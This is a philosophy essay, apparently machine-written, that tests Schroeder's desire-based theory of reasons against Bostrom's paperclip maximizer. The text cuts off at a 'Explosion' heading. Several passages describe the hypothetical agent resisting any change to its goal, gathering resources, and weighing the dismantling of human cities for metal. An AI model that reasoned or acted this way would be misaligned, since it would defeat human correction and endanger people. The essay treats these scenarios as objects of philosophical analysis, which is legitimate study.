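# Whether a paperclip maximizer has moral reasons under Schroeder's hypotheticalism

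## Desire-based reasons and the agent with one goal

Hypotheticalism is a theory of reasons for action that the philosopher Mark Schroeder set out in 2007, most fully in his book *Slaves of the Passions*. It holds that whenever someone has a reason to do something, one of that person's own desires explains why. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and wants nothing else for its own sake. If every reason rests on a desire, this agent seems to have no reason not to harm people, except where harming them would mean fewer paperclips. Yet it is natural to think that everyone has a reason not to harm people, whatever they want. Schroeder's answer is that almost any desire might support moral reasons, and an agent with a single strange desire is one of the hardest tests of that proposal.

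### Ronnie and Bradley

Normative reasons are considerations that count in favour of an action, whether or not they move the agent, while motivating reasons are the considerations on which people in fact act. Schroeder (2010), in *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, stresses that his theory concerns objective normative reasons, which are truths about the world that favour an action even when the agent does not know them. If there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason for a keen dancer to go even if she has not heard about it. So the claim that an agent has a reason to leave people unharmed does not imply that it will do so, and it might have much better reasons to harm them.

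The theory starts from an example in Schroeder's (2007) *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, in which two people are invited to the same party. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder mentions no other difference between them, so their reasons presumably differ because they like or want different things.

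A desire-based theory of reasons, also called a Humean theory after David Hume, generalises from Ronnie's case to the claim that whether an agent has a reason always depends on that agent's desires. The case alone does not establish this claim. Nearly everyone can agree that Ronnie's love of dancing affects what he has reason to do, but many opponents of the Humean view think it does so only in combination with a further reason, such as a reason to do what one enjoys, that does not depend on desire. Schroeder bets that one kind of explanation covers every reason and that Ronnie's case shows what it looks like. Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, ultimately rejects the theory but sees why people find it appealing, since it handles the simple cases well and needs no obscure normative entities beyond agents and their desires.

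Schroeder begins with an example about parties rather than with moral reasons because, as McPherson explains in *Mark Schroeder’s Hypotheticalism*, the informative reasons are those that one person has and another lacks. Similarly, to find out what an ancestor is, it helps to take someone who is an ancestor of some people and not of others, and ask what makes the difference. McPherson doubts that Schroeder applies this method evenly, because desires that rest on false beliefs typically seem to give no reasons at all, and a full comparison would have included them from the start.

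### The definition of a reason

McPherson quotes the definition at the heart of the theory from Schroeder's book. Lightly rearranged, it runs as follows. R is a reason for X to do A just in case there is some p such that:

1. p is the object of one of X's desires; and
2. R is true, and its truth helps to explain why X's doing A promotes p.

For Ronnie, R is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, A is going to the party, and p is that Ronnie dances. He wants to dance, and R helps explain why going would serve that desire.

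Schroeder means this as a reductive account of what it is to be a reason, since desire, truth, explanation and promotion are all supposed to be non-normative. An agent who meets the two conditions has a reason, whether or not the desire is decent or sensible. Schroeder accepts that a woman who wants to be a successful axe-murderer has some reason to practise swinging an axe, though he thinks it a very poor one. A desire for paperclips can therefore give an agent reasons just as any other desire can.

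The object of a desire is a state of affairs, which can be quite different from the action that serves the desire. Ronnie wants to dance, so he has a reason to go where there is dancing. In the same way, a desire for paperclips could explain a reason to do something that looks nothing like making paperclips. Schroeder's hope of accounting for morality depends on this difference between what an agent wants and what it has reason to do.

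"Some p" means that one desire is enough to give an agent a reason. To show that a human being lacks a reason, one would therefore have to check all of her many desires, whereas for an agent with one desire, one would have to check only that desire.

R need only be part of the explanation. Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, thinks this makes far too many things count as reasons. Suppose he wants to get to work in comfort, and making friends would help because a friend might give him a lift. Part of the explanation is that the government maintains a road between his house and his workplace. The definition then makes the existence of the road a reason for him to make friends, which it surely isn't. Perhaps Schroeder could tighten the clause, but he needs it to be loose, since each desire would account for very few reasons under a stricter version. Evers interprets the clause as requiring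 R to be true in the actual world and to explain there, so the existence of fairies gives nobody a reason for anything.

An action promotes a desire, roughly, when it makes the desired outcome more likely. Philosophers disagree about what the action should be compared with, and the answer greatly affects how many reasons there are.

### The desire stays in the background

On this definition, Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing. Schroeder calls Ronnie's desire to dance a background condition, which must hold for the fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. He compares this to the conditions for being a carrot or being president of the United States, which are not parts of the carrot or the president.

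One argument for this view is that it makes ordinary speech literally true, since people say that the dancing is Ronnie's reason to go. Another is that someone who wants coffee can deliberate well by thinking "there is coffee at the Mill" and setting off, without dwelling on his desire. If good deliberation is about one's reasons, the desire is not one of them. Sobel, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that a man who reminded himself each morning that he likes coffee would be wasting time but not reasoning badly, and that the usual thought may be shorthand for a longer one that mentions the desire.

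The dispute matters here because it affects whether different people can have the same reason. If the desire were part of the reason, Ronnie's full reason would be that there will be dancing and that Ronnie likes dancing. Bradley's would be a different fact, and in general no two people could have the same reason. If desires are in the background, the same fact can be a reason for two agents because of two unrelated desires. But Schroeder grants that even on the rival view there might be *actions* that everyone has some reason to do, though they would have no single reason in common. The question of whether the paperclip agent has any reason to spare people therefore arises on both views.

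Moving the desire into the background is also supposed to soften the complaint that Humeans look for moral reasons in the wrong place. If the paperclip agent has a reason to help someone in need, the reason is the need, and the agent's interest in paperclips only explains why the need counts as a reason. Sobel doubts that this will satisfy anyone who felt the complaint, and the paperclip case suggests he is right, because people object to paperclips having any role in the explanation.

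### Reasons for everyone

Desires vary from person to person, so if every reason depends on a desire, it is hard to see how anything could be a reason for everyone. This is the too-few-reasons objection. Schroeder's example is Liz, who does not care about morality, other people's pain or their approval. If torturing children is wrong, it seems that Liz still has a reason not to do it. Some philosophers have kept the link between reasons and desires and given up a common assumption about morality. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong, Gilbert Harman argued that wrongness is relative to the people who have the relevant reasons, and Philippa Foot held that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Others take the difficulty as proof that the desire-based theory is false.

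The kind of reasons Liz seems to have are agent-neutral. In Schroeder's stock example, the fact that Katie needs help seems to be a reason to help her, whatever one's interests are. The sentence "the fact that Katie needs help is a reason to help her" doesn't specify whose reason it is, but Schroeder thinks such sentences tacitly refer to a group. As Evers reports the definition, an agent-neutral reason is a reason for all of *us*, where the context determines who "we" are. In the strongest case, "we" are all possible agents.

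Whether the paperclip agent is relevant depends on which agents moral reasons must bind. It is a counterexample only to the most ambitious claim, that moral reasons are reasons for every possible agent, whatever it desires. McPherson recounts that Schroeder has two narrower readings to fall back on. On one, moral reasons need only bind every possible human agent, and might not bind an intelligent but diabolical Martian. On the other, they need only bind people around here. If either reading is good enough, the paperclip agent can lack moral reasons without counting against the theory.

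### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal was to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He wanted to show that an artificial mind need not share human motives. The choice of paperclips was deliberate. The Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* page, on a website for research into the safety of AI, explains that nobody is likely to build such a thing and that paperclips carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Versions of the story differ in detail. In Bostrom's the agent makes the paperclips, and in the Alignment Forum's it collects them. For a test of Schroeder's theory the following version is the most useful:

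- The agent has exactly one final goal, that there be as many paperclips as possible. It does not matter who makes them or owns them. Anything else it pursues, it pursues as a means.
- The goal has no limit. However many paperclips there are, one more is an improvement.
- Its beliefs about the world, including its beliefs about people, are accurate.
- It reasons well about means and ends, and acts on the results.

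The last two conditions rule out an uninteresting explanation of any harm the agent does to people, namely that it misunderstood what would serve its goal. They do not give the agent its reasons, since objective reasons hold whether or not anyone notices them. The conditions also don't specify how powerful the agent is. Bostrom's agent is far more powerful than human beings, but a weaker agent could fit the description too, and it might have more to fear or to gain from people.

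It seems better to count an unlimited goal as one desire than as an endless series of desires (for at least one paperclip, for at least two, and so on), because the series adds no variety to what the agent wants. Bostrom remarks that humans, by contrast, have so many competing drives, plans and ideals that there is often no obvious way to identify their top goal, if they have one.

This is a thought experiment and describes no existing AI system, but a merely possible agent without moral reasons is enough to refute the claim that every possible agent has them. The argument does require that such an agent could exist in principle. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, quotes a thesis of Bostrom's that supports this, namely that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal.

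The definition also requires the agent to have a *desire*, and one might doubt that a machine's goal is one. As Gregory notes, Schroeder first uses the word as a placeholder for whatever psychological state explains the reason in Ronnie's case. Later in the book, Schroeder argues that this state is a desire in something like the ordinary philosophical sense, which Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, describes as "a motivating state that enables us to act on and respond to reasons". On McPherson's fuller gloss, a desire for something directs one's attention to considerations that, given one's beliefs, would tend to bring it about, and leads one to believe that those considerations are reasons.

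A bare tendency to produce paperclips would not amount to a desire, since a wire-bending machine in a stationery factory has that tendency too. Even a disposition that works through an agent's beliefs may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault and, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. He does not want to double-fault. Unlike him, the maximizer looks for ways to get paperclips and drops those that fail.

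It is less certain that the maximizer has the other parts of desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* lists motivation, attention, feeling and possibly evaluation among the components of a typical desire. The thought experiment grants the maximizer motivation and attention. It also grants that the agent treats facts about paperclips as counting for or against its options, which is meant to stand in for believing that they are reasons. It grants no pleasure in paperclips and no conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that desire requires feeling can deny that the maximizer desires anything, but this denial has too strong a consequence. By the definition, the agent would have no reasons at all, even to make paperclips, and Evers reports Schroeder's view that something without desires is hardly an agent. Sharadin ignores the differences between goals, desires and ends when discussing artificial agents'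 reasons. If we do the same, the maximizer has one desire, and the definition applies to it directly. That Katie needs help is a reason for it to help her if, and only if, her need helps to explain why helping her promotes there being as many paperclips as possible.

The paperclip maximizer may have moral reasons, such as reasons to help Katie or at least to leave her alone. Or its one goal may support only the reasons that nearly any goal would, such as reasons to survive and to gather resources. If it does have moral reasons, it is unclear how weighty they are compared with its reasons to turn everything within reach into paperclips. The number of desires an agent has may also matter, because Schroeder now prefers a weaker claim than the one in his book, on which each agent need only have some desire or other that explains the moral reason. The maximizer has only one desire that might explain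 it, compared with Ronnie's thousands.

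## When an action promotes a goal

Whether the maximizer has a reason to help Katie depends on how much an action must contribute to a goal to count as promoting it. If the action must contribute a great deal, the maximizer has few reasons and probably no moral ones. If almost any contribution is enough, the maximizer may have reasons to help nearly everyone, but it may also have reasons to do terrible things to them. Promotion also determines whether it has reasons to survive and gather resources, so one can't use a lower standard for moral reasons than for the others.

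### Three routes home

Schroeder argues for an easy standard by showing the problems with harder ones. On the hardest standard, a desire supports only the action that one desires to perform. Schroeder attributes a version of this view to Christine Korsgaard. It fails in Ronnie's case, because he wants to dance but has a reason to go to a party. A more common view is that an action promotes a desire only if it is necessary for getting what one wants. Schroeder suspects that people hold this view because they are thinking, as Kant was, about what someone *must* do. He thinks it works much less well as an account of reasons.

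His example is a drive home from work. You want to be home by six and can take one of three routes:

- Timely will certainly get you home by six, but it goes through an ugly part of town.
- Compromise is prettier and gives you a fifty-fifty chance.
- Scenic is exactly as pretty as Compromise and will certainly get you home late.

Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, because you might get home in time by the other. So on the common view you have a reason to take one of them, but no reason to take Timely and no reason to take Compromise. That is hard to believe. Suppose you also want a pleasant drive. Compromise might then be the best route, but Scenic never could be, because it is no prettier and can't get you home in time. Compromise must therefore have something in its favour that Scenic lacks, and it has this whether or not you care about scenery. Schroeder then lowers the odds that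 Compromise gets you home in time to a third, a quarter and finally one per cent. Each time, you would need to care more about scenery for Compromise to beat Timely, but Compromise still beats Scenic. It seems that an action can promote a desire even if it makes success only very slightly more likely.

Schroeder needs this result because he thinks that morally correct behaviour might serve almost any desire about as well as Compromise serves yours when the odds are tiny.

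The maximizer has no second desire like the desire for scenery, so while Timely is open, a tiny reason to take Compromise would never change what it ought to do. But if roadworks closed Timely, it would have to choose between Compromise and Scenic, and the tiny reason would decide which it ought to take. The argument therefore seems to work for an agent with one desire too, but all of its evidence is comparative. Compromise does better than Scenic and worse than Timely, and Schroeder grants that nothing in the example gives you a reason to choose it *over* Timely.

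### Doing nothing

To turn this into a definition, Schroeder needs a baseline, a probability of success with which to compare the action. In the passage that Evers quotes from the book, the baseline is the likelihood of p if the agent does nothing, which Schroeder also describes as the status quo. Writing pr(p | A) for the probability of p given A:

X's doing A promotes p if and only if pr(p | X does A) > pr(p | X does nothing).

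Suppose a driver who does nothing stays in the office car park and has no chance of being home by six. Scenic also leaves her with no chance, Timely raises the probability to 1, and Compromise raises it to a half, or to one per cent in the last version. The formula therefore gives the results Schroeder wants. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, apply the formula to someone who wants $100. If her probability of getting the money is .002 if she does nothing and .01 if she buys a lottery ticket, buying the ticket promotes her desire.

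Evers asks what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting absolutely still, nobody could have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make an outcome likelier than sitting still makes it. But people can have such reasons. If it means carrying on with whatever one was doing, such as staring out of the window, nobody could have a reason to carry on. If it means doing anything other than A, and A is giving Katie £100, then giving her £99 and giving her £101 both count as doing nothing. Giving her £100 rather than either of those amounts may make no difference to whether one gets what one wants.

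*Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (Behrends and DiPaolo 2011) describes a case in which Austin wants something to happen, and a man called Black has arranged things so that it will happen if Austin does nothing and not otherwise. Austin plainly has a reason to do nothing, yet by Schroeder's formula doing nothing can't promote his desire. Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* gives a more ordinary version, in which you will receive £1,000 for doing nothing for ten minutes. Elson isn't much troubled by the vagueness of "doing nothing", since our reasons might be vague in the same way. But he thinks it is a serious problem that nobody could have a reason to do nothing, and an instance of a problem with most proposed baselines, which he calls the sticky baseline. If promotion means exceeding some level, nobody can have a reason merely to reach that level or stay there.

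Stickiness is a bigger problem for morality than these cases suggest. Many moral reasons are reasons to refrain from something, and Liz can usually refrain from torturing anyone by doing nothing. If doing nothing is the baseline, no desire of hers could give her a reason to refrain. Schroeder might reply that Liz has a reason *against* torture, and that an agent has a reason against an action when it makes something she wants less likely than doing nothing would. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that the maximizer has a reason against harming people only if harming them would be worse for paperclips than doing nothing.

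In another of Behrends and DiPaolo's cases, Julie presses a button that guarantees what she wants. If she hadn't pressed it, Black would have brought about the same result. Behrends and DiPaolo find it implausible that Black's mere presence could stop Julie from promoting her desire, since he plays no part in what happens. Others deny that anything promotes a desire that is certain to be satisfied anyway. Sharadin and Dellsén attribute this view to Eden Lin and to Fischer, who defends the probabilistic approach against such cases in *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017). For the maximizer, at least, Lin and Fischer seem to be right. It doesn't care who makes the paperclips, so it achieves nothing by making one that somebody else would have made.

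### What the agent would otherwise have done

Stephen Finlay has proposed a different baseline, the probability of the outcome if the agent does *not* do A. Sharadin argues against it with a story about Artie, who wants a job and can send one of three emails. He will get the job if he writes to the department chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president. If he doesn't write to the chair, he will write to the dean, so he is certain to get the job either way. By Finlay's formula, then, writing to the chair doesn't promote his goal, although it guarantees the job.

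The story is based on Behrends and DiPaolo's case in which Debbie has three buttons, two of which would satisfy her desire. They also argue against Finlay's verdict, on the grounds that Debbie clearly has more reason to press a button that works than the one that doesn't, so she must have some reason to press a working one.

On Lin's account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of the outcome above its baseline, the probability just before the action. This is probably the most natural proposal. In Sharadin's counterexample, Artie now has a job and is deciding how to publish in the hope of getting tenure.

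| Artie's plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 |
| Never publish | .02 | .001 |

Before Artie chooses, his chance of tenure is .88 × .95 + .10 × .75 + .02 × .001, or about .91. If he settles on publishing sporadically, it falls to .75. So by Lin's formula, publishing sporadically sets his goal back instead of promoting it. Yet his chance would be only .001 if he never published, so he surely has some reason to publish sporadically, even if he has more reason to publish regularly. Lin is aware of cases like this and thinks the odd verdict may be worth accepting for an otherwise good theory.

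Elson thinks the problem is that both baselines depend on what the agent is disposed to do, which seems irrelevant to what the agent has reason to do. Suppose Debbie has only two buttons, one of which works. On Lin's formula, she has a reason to press the right one as long as there is the slightest chance that she will press the wrong one. Once she is certain to press the right one, pressing it can't make success any likelier, so she no longer has a reason to press it. We could then never explain that certainty by saying that she had a reason to press the button. Elson considers a defence on which Debbie still has a reason against pressing the wrong button, and so has most reason to press the right one. He thinks this doesn't justify saying that she has no reason at all in favour of pressing a button that will get her what she wants.

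This result is worst for the maximizer, which by stipulation reasons well and acts on its conclusions. If it is certain to take whichever option is best for paperclips, the prospects for paperclips already reflect that choice, so by Lin's formula its best action promotes nothing. The maximizer would have no reason to pursue its goal, because it pursues the goal so reliably. Finlay's baseline has a milder but still strange effect. If the maximizer didn't take its second-best option, it would take the best, so only the best option ever promotes the goal.

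Evers's more general worry is that nothing may make one baseline the correct one. In that case, agents have reasons only relative to a baseline. An agent might have a reason to stop torturing the cat relative to one baseline but not another, and then it would be neither true nor false that he simply has a reason to stop. Evers also does not expect the usual baselines to support a reason to help Katie. Doing nothing normally involves doing something else instead, and most desires (for ice cream, say) are so remote from anything that helping Katie might achieve that helping her promotes them no better than the alternative does.

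### Contrastive promotion and a very low baseline

Sharadin and Dellsén accept the relativity that worries Evers and build it into promotion itself. On their contrastive view, an action promotes a goal only as compared with another action. In the simple probabilistic version:

Doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if pr(G | A) > pr(G | B).

Artie promotes his getting the job by writing to the chair rather than the president, but not by writing to the chair rather than the dean. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes his getting tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't. Austin promotes his desire by doing nothing rather than something. These verdicts all seem correct, and none depends on what the agent was likely to do. The view also fits the three routes very well, since Schroeder's evidence there was a series of comparisons.

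When people say only that an action promotes a goal, Sharadin and Dellsén treat the remark as shorthand for a comparison with another action, which is understood from the conversation. Normally the comparison is with not doing the action. If Artie asks whether to email the dean, we can simply tell him that it would help. But the same answer might mislead him if he is deciding whether to email the dean or the chair.

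If promotion is contrastive, the reasons that rest on it must be contrastive too. Sharadin uses this consequence to resist Bostrom's argument that almost any goal favours gathering resources. It also affects what would count as finding a moral reason. Someone who hopes the maximizer has a reason to spare people presumably wants it to have a reason to spare them rather than kill them, not just a reason to spare them rather than melt down its own paperclips.

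Elson thinks that contrastivism has problems of its own and that a single baseline can still work if it is low enough. On his minimal probabilism, an action promotes an outcome when it makes the outcome likelier than it would have been if the agent had done "something (anything) else". It seems better to read this as requiring the action to make the outcome likelier than at least one alternative would. Sharadin seems to read it as requiring a comparison with every alternative, but that fits poorly with Elson's remarks that the baseline should be as low as is reasonably possible and that his view makes reasons easy to have. In Elson's example, Rhys wants to win a bicycle in a raffle with 500 tickets, and he can buy ten tickets, one or none. Buying one promotes his winning because it gives him a better chance than buying none, however likely he was to buy ten. Buying ten promotes it more.

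This makes the baseline much less of a problem, because only the worst available option is at the baseline, and few people would insist that there is a reason to take that option. Roughly, an action promotes a goal in Elson's sense whenever it promotes the goal, in the contrastive sense, over some alternative. So the two views can agree on every comparison between options. They differ over whether being better than a bad alternative is enough to give an agent a reason to do something, and not just a reason to do it rather than that alternative. If it is, agents have some reason to do nearly everything they can do, apart from the very worst. That helps someone looking for universal moral reasons, but it makes reasons to do wrong just as easy to find.

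### Coming closer to what one wants

All the accounts so far explain promotion in terms of probability, but Sharadin argues that one can promote some desires without making them more likely to be satisfied. Suppose an ascetic desires that none of his desires be satisfied. This desire can't be satisfied, because satisfying it would mean that one of his desires was satisfied, so its probability of satisfaction is always zero. Yet a pill that frustrated most of his other desires would seem to bring him closer to what he wants. Lin replies that we are probably crediting the ascetic with a second desire, that *as few* of his desires as possible be satisfied, and that this second desire explains his reason to take the pill.

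Sharadin's alternative is that an action promotes a goal when it improves the fit between the goal and the world, meaning how closely the world matches the goal's content. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. Counting each further grain therefore promotes her goal, whatever her chances of finishing.

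Fit alone gives the wrong answer about lotteries, because someone who wants $100 and spends a dollar on a ticket will most likely end up a dollar further from her goal. So Sharadin at first held that an action promotes a goal if it improves fit *or* raises the probability of success. With Dellsén he later rejected this combination, because an action can do a little good in one way and great damage in the other. Suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. She can swap them all for a one per cent chance of 100 bars, her only way of ever getting 100. The swap raises the probability of success, so it counts as promoting her desire. Or suppose she has no bars but holds 49 of the 100 tickets in a lottery for 100 bars, and can swap the tickets for a single bar. This swap improves the fit, so it counts too, even though both swaps are obviously foolish.

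Their final account combines fit and probability in one number. Let F(o, D) measure how well an outcome o fits a desire D, from 0 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. The expected fit of an action is the average fit of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability:

EF(A, D) = Σ pr(o | A) × F(o, D).

Doing A rather than B promotes D if and only if EF(A, D) > EF(B, D), where EF is expected fit. If fit grows in proportion to the number of bars, each swap lowers Annie's expected fit from .49 to .01. Sharadin and Dellsén don't require fit to be proportional, and allow that it may vary with how much an agent cares about getting the last few bars. But either swap would be an improvement only on a very peculiar measure of fit.

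### A goal that is a quantity

The maximizer needs something like this too. A formula about the probability of p requires a p that either comes true or doesn't. Suppose p is "that there be as many paperclips as possible", and that this simply means the number reaches N, the most the universe could hold. Wasting one piece of wire might then make the goal permanently unreachable. After that, nothing could make success more likely, so on every probabilistic account the agent would have no reason to make another paperclip. This clearly misdescribes an agent for which one more paperclip is always an improvement.

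The obvious repair is to replace the probability of success with the *expected number* of paperclips, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. An action then promotes the goal if its expected number is higher than that of whatever the account compares it with. This assumes that each additional paperclip counts equally, which doesn't follow from more being better alone. An even chance of 90 paperclips or none has an expected number of 45, so it ranks above a certain 40, but an agent that cared less about each further paperclip might sensibly take the 40.

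If there is a maximum number of paperclips, N, we can let the fit of n paperclips be n/N, and expected fit will rank options exactly as expected number does. If there is no maximum, fit can't keep rising at a constant rate without passing 1, so it has to level off, and expected fit will sometimes rank a safe option above a gamble with a higher expected number. Expected number is therefore the simpler measure for an agent that values every paperclip equally.

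Suppose the maximizer runs a factory near some human cities and has three options. If it idles, the wire already in the factory will yield an expected 10 units of paperclips, where a unit is some large fixed number. If it trades with the humans for more wire, the expected yield is 40. If it dismantles their cities for the metal, the expected yield is 90, allowing for the chance that they stop it. Suppose also that the maximizer is certain to choose the best option, and would choose the next best if that one were unavailable. The table shows which options promote its goal on each account.

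| Baseline or comparison | Idling (10) | Trading (40) | Dismantling (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not doing the action | No | No | Yes |
| Prospects before the action | No | No | No |
| Worst available option | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contrastive | Over neither | Over idling | Over idling and over trading |

By Schroeder's own formula, trading with the humans and dismantling their cities both promote the maximizer's goal, so it has a reason to do each. If reasons are contrastive, it has a reason to trade rather than do nothing and a reason to dismantle the cities rather than trade, but no reason to trade rather than dismantle them, which is the reason the humans need.

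Elson's account agrees with Schroeder's here only because idling is the worst option available. If the maximizer could also melt down its finished paperclips, for an expected yield of 0, idling would promote its goal in Elson's sense because it would no longer be the worst option. The maximizer would then have a reason to idle and so leave the humans alone.

Differences in how many paperclips actions yield determine which reasons the maximizer has, but they needn't match differences in the weight of those reasons, since Schroeder denies that a reason's weight varies with how well the action promotes a desire. The maximizer has a reason to help Katie rather than idle if helping her would raise the expected number of paperclips even slightly, but it has a reason to help her rather than spend the same hour bending wire only if helping her would yield more paperclips.

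## The argument that almost any desire supports moral reasons

Schroeder's attempt to explain universal moral reasons begins with a non-moral example. Susan wants a cup of coffee and knows there is some in the lounge. She also wants to discuss an idea, and philosophers tend to gather around coffee and talk about their work. The fact that there is coffee in the lounge helps explain why going there would get her both a drink and a conversation. Each desire therefore makes that fact a reason for her to go, and it would still be a reason if she lost only one of them.

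Susan's reason still depends on her having at least one of two fairly ordinary desires. As Evers points out, someone who wants neither coffee nor philosophical conversation has no such reason to go to the lounge, and few philosophers would be content with a morality that bound only people with one of a few particular desires. Schroeder therefore extends the list of supporting desires until it includes anything an agent could want. His overdetermination hypothesis is that some reasons, perhaps including moral ones, have the support of any possible desire, or nearly any. Applied to Katie, the argument runs as follows:

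1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote at least one of their desires.
2. Everyone who can have reasons at all has at least one desire.
3. Whatever someone desires, the fact that Katie needs help helps to explain why helping her would promote that desire.
4. So the fact that Katie needs help is a reason for everyone to help her.

The argument is valid, and its first two premises come from Schroeder's definition of a reason and his view that something without desires is hardly an agent. The controversial claim is that Katie's need is connected in this way with every desire. Schroeder leaves room for a few exceptions. These would not matter for Ronnie, because he has plenty of other desires that might support the reason. But if the maximizer's only desire, for paperclips, is one of the exceptions, it has no reason to help Katie.

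In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder uses the hypothesis to show that a desire-based theory is logically consistent with reasons that everyone has, and does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. He says only that it is "not incredibly implausible" to compare moral behaviour with taking Compromise at tiny odds. He admits that the hypothesis needs "a great deal of defense", and that someone would have to explain why it holds for the actions we think are right. He similarly describes the whole book as a possibility proof that one can defend the Humean theory. The maximizer can have moral reasons without contradiction, but that gives us little ground for thinking that it does.

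Evers also doubts that the hypothesis would satisfy everyone, even if true. Philosophers such as Kant and Mackie may have meant that moral reasons don't depend on the content of one's desires, but on Schroeder's view each person's reason depends on the content of some desire that person has. Anyone who objects to paperclips having a role in the explanation is unlikely to be satisfied that a love of dancing could have the same role. Evers sets this worry aside to ask whether the hypothesis is true.

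### Mary's shoes

The best worked example in Schroeder's book concerns belief. Mary wants a new pair of shoes. In a passage that Evers quotes, Schroeder argues that this desire gives her a reason, for any proposition, to believe it only if it is true. One mistake might lead to another, and so on, until she is wrong about something that makes it hard to get the shoes. If she is wrong about what day it is, she may be wrong about whether the shop is open. A false belief about the history of the calendar would probably take longer to cause trouble, but could do so in the same way.

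The definition of a reason requires some fact to be Mary's reason, and presumably this is the fact that the proposition is false. That fact helps explain why she is more likely to get her shoes if she doesn't believe the proposition.

The same argument applies if we replace the shoes with paperclips. If the maximizer is wrong about the melting point of zinc, it may ruin a batch of galvanised wire. If it is wrong about Portuguese grammar, it may misread the label on a crate and send the wire to the wrong factory. The argument may even work better for the maximizer than for Mary. Her desire is satisfied once she has the shoes, but the maximizer's is never fully satisfied, so an error always has more time to do damage. The maximizer also reasons well, so it would draw more conclusions from a false belief than a less thorough reasoner would. We have stipulated that its beliefs about the world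 are accurate, but a proposition's falsity can still be a reason for it not to believe that proposition, at least if promotion doesn't depend on what the agent was going to do anyway.

Evers thinks the example fails even for Mary. He considers a true but highly abstract proposition of metaphysics. There may be some chance that believing it will affect whether she gets her shoes, but there is also some chance that *not* believing it will *not* affect whether she gets them. Evers supposes that these chances are equal, which he thinks is generous to Schroeder, and concludes that believing the proposition makes her no more likely to get the shoes.

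Evers should instead compare the probability that Mary gets the shoes if she believes the proposition with the probability that she gets them if she doesn't. Suppose that in half of the possible cases she gets the shoes whatever she believes, and that in the other half she gets them only if she believes the proposition. The chance that believing it affects her success is then a half, and so is the chance that not believing it has no effect. By Evers's reasoning, the belief doesn't promote her desire, even though it raises her probability of getting the shoes from a half to 1.

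Evers also tests a different claim from Schroeder's, namely that Mary has a reason to believe something true. Schroeder claims that she has a reason to believe a proposition *only if* it is true, and she can always comply with that by having no opinion. To test his claim, we should consider a false metaphysical proposition and ask whether she would do better without believing it.

A better objection is that Mary might not have a reason to avoid every false belief. Some false beliefs may never affect whether she gets her shoes, or may be as likely to help as to hinder. Schroeder needs each one to do more harm than good on balance. This is plausible for false beliefs in general, since a plan that rests on a mistake usually needs some luck to succeed, but it is much harder to show for every proposition. Some abstract mistakes would be disastrous for the maximizer. A few metaphysicians hold that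 there are no composite objects, only particles in various arrangements. If they are wrong and the maximizer came to agree with them, it might conclude that there could never be any paperclips and shut down its factories. But a mistake about the nature of numbers might do no damage. So the maximizer seems to have a reason to avoid most errors, though perhaps not all. Mary, Ronnie and Liz also have reasons to avoid most errors, each because of a different desire.

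### From Katie's need to paperclips

Gregory derives a moral reason in a similar way, building on his example of the comfortable journey to work. A friend might give him a lift, and murderers find it hard to make friends, so his desire for comfort gives him a reason not to murder anyone. Many other desires would presumably do the same. But people avoid those they know or suspect to be murderers, so an agent whose murders nobody would ever discover could kill people and still have a friend to give it a lift.

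For Katie we want the more specific claim that her need is itself the reason. Suppose a shelf has fallen on her in a warehouse, she can't get up, and the maximizer could easily lift it. Her need is a reason for the maximizer to lift the shelf only if doing so would raise the expected number of paperclips and her being trapped helps explain why.

If Katie operates a wire mill, both conditions can easily hold. The mill stands idle while she is under the shelf and will start again once she is free, so her need explains why helping her would produce more wire. But suppose lifting the shelf would be useful only because there is a box of steel behind it. The maximizer would then gain just as much if nobody were lying there, so the steel would be a reason to lift the shelf but Katie's need would not.

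Now suppose that Katie is a retired poet. Someone who hopes for a universal moral reason might point out that a person who recovers can go on to do all sorts of things, and that some of them might result in more paperclips. She might vote for a railway to the steelworks. But she might also campaign against the mine that supplies it. Let *g* be the number of extra paperclips to expect from the helpful things she might do, with each possible gain multiplied by its probability. Let *h* be the corresponding figure for paperclips lost through the unhelpful things she might do, and *c* the number that the maximizer gives up by spending its time on the shelf. Helping her then promotes the maximizer's goal, compared with leaving her there, if and only if

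*g* > *h* + *c*.

The argument about Mary needed a similar inequality, and we had reason to think it would usually hold, because false beliefs tend to spoil plans of any kind. There seems to be no similar reason to think that people's recovery from misfortune tends to increase the number of paperclips. People make steel into bridges and cars, and most would object to an agent that wanted all of it for paperclips. So the derivation fails at the step from Katie's recovery to more paperclips, because her recovery could as easily lead to fewer.

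If the maximizer were weak and depended on human industry, *g* might be larger than *h* + *c* for most people. It would then have a reason to help most people, but only because of facts about its situation that could easily have been different.

### Explosion

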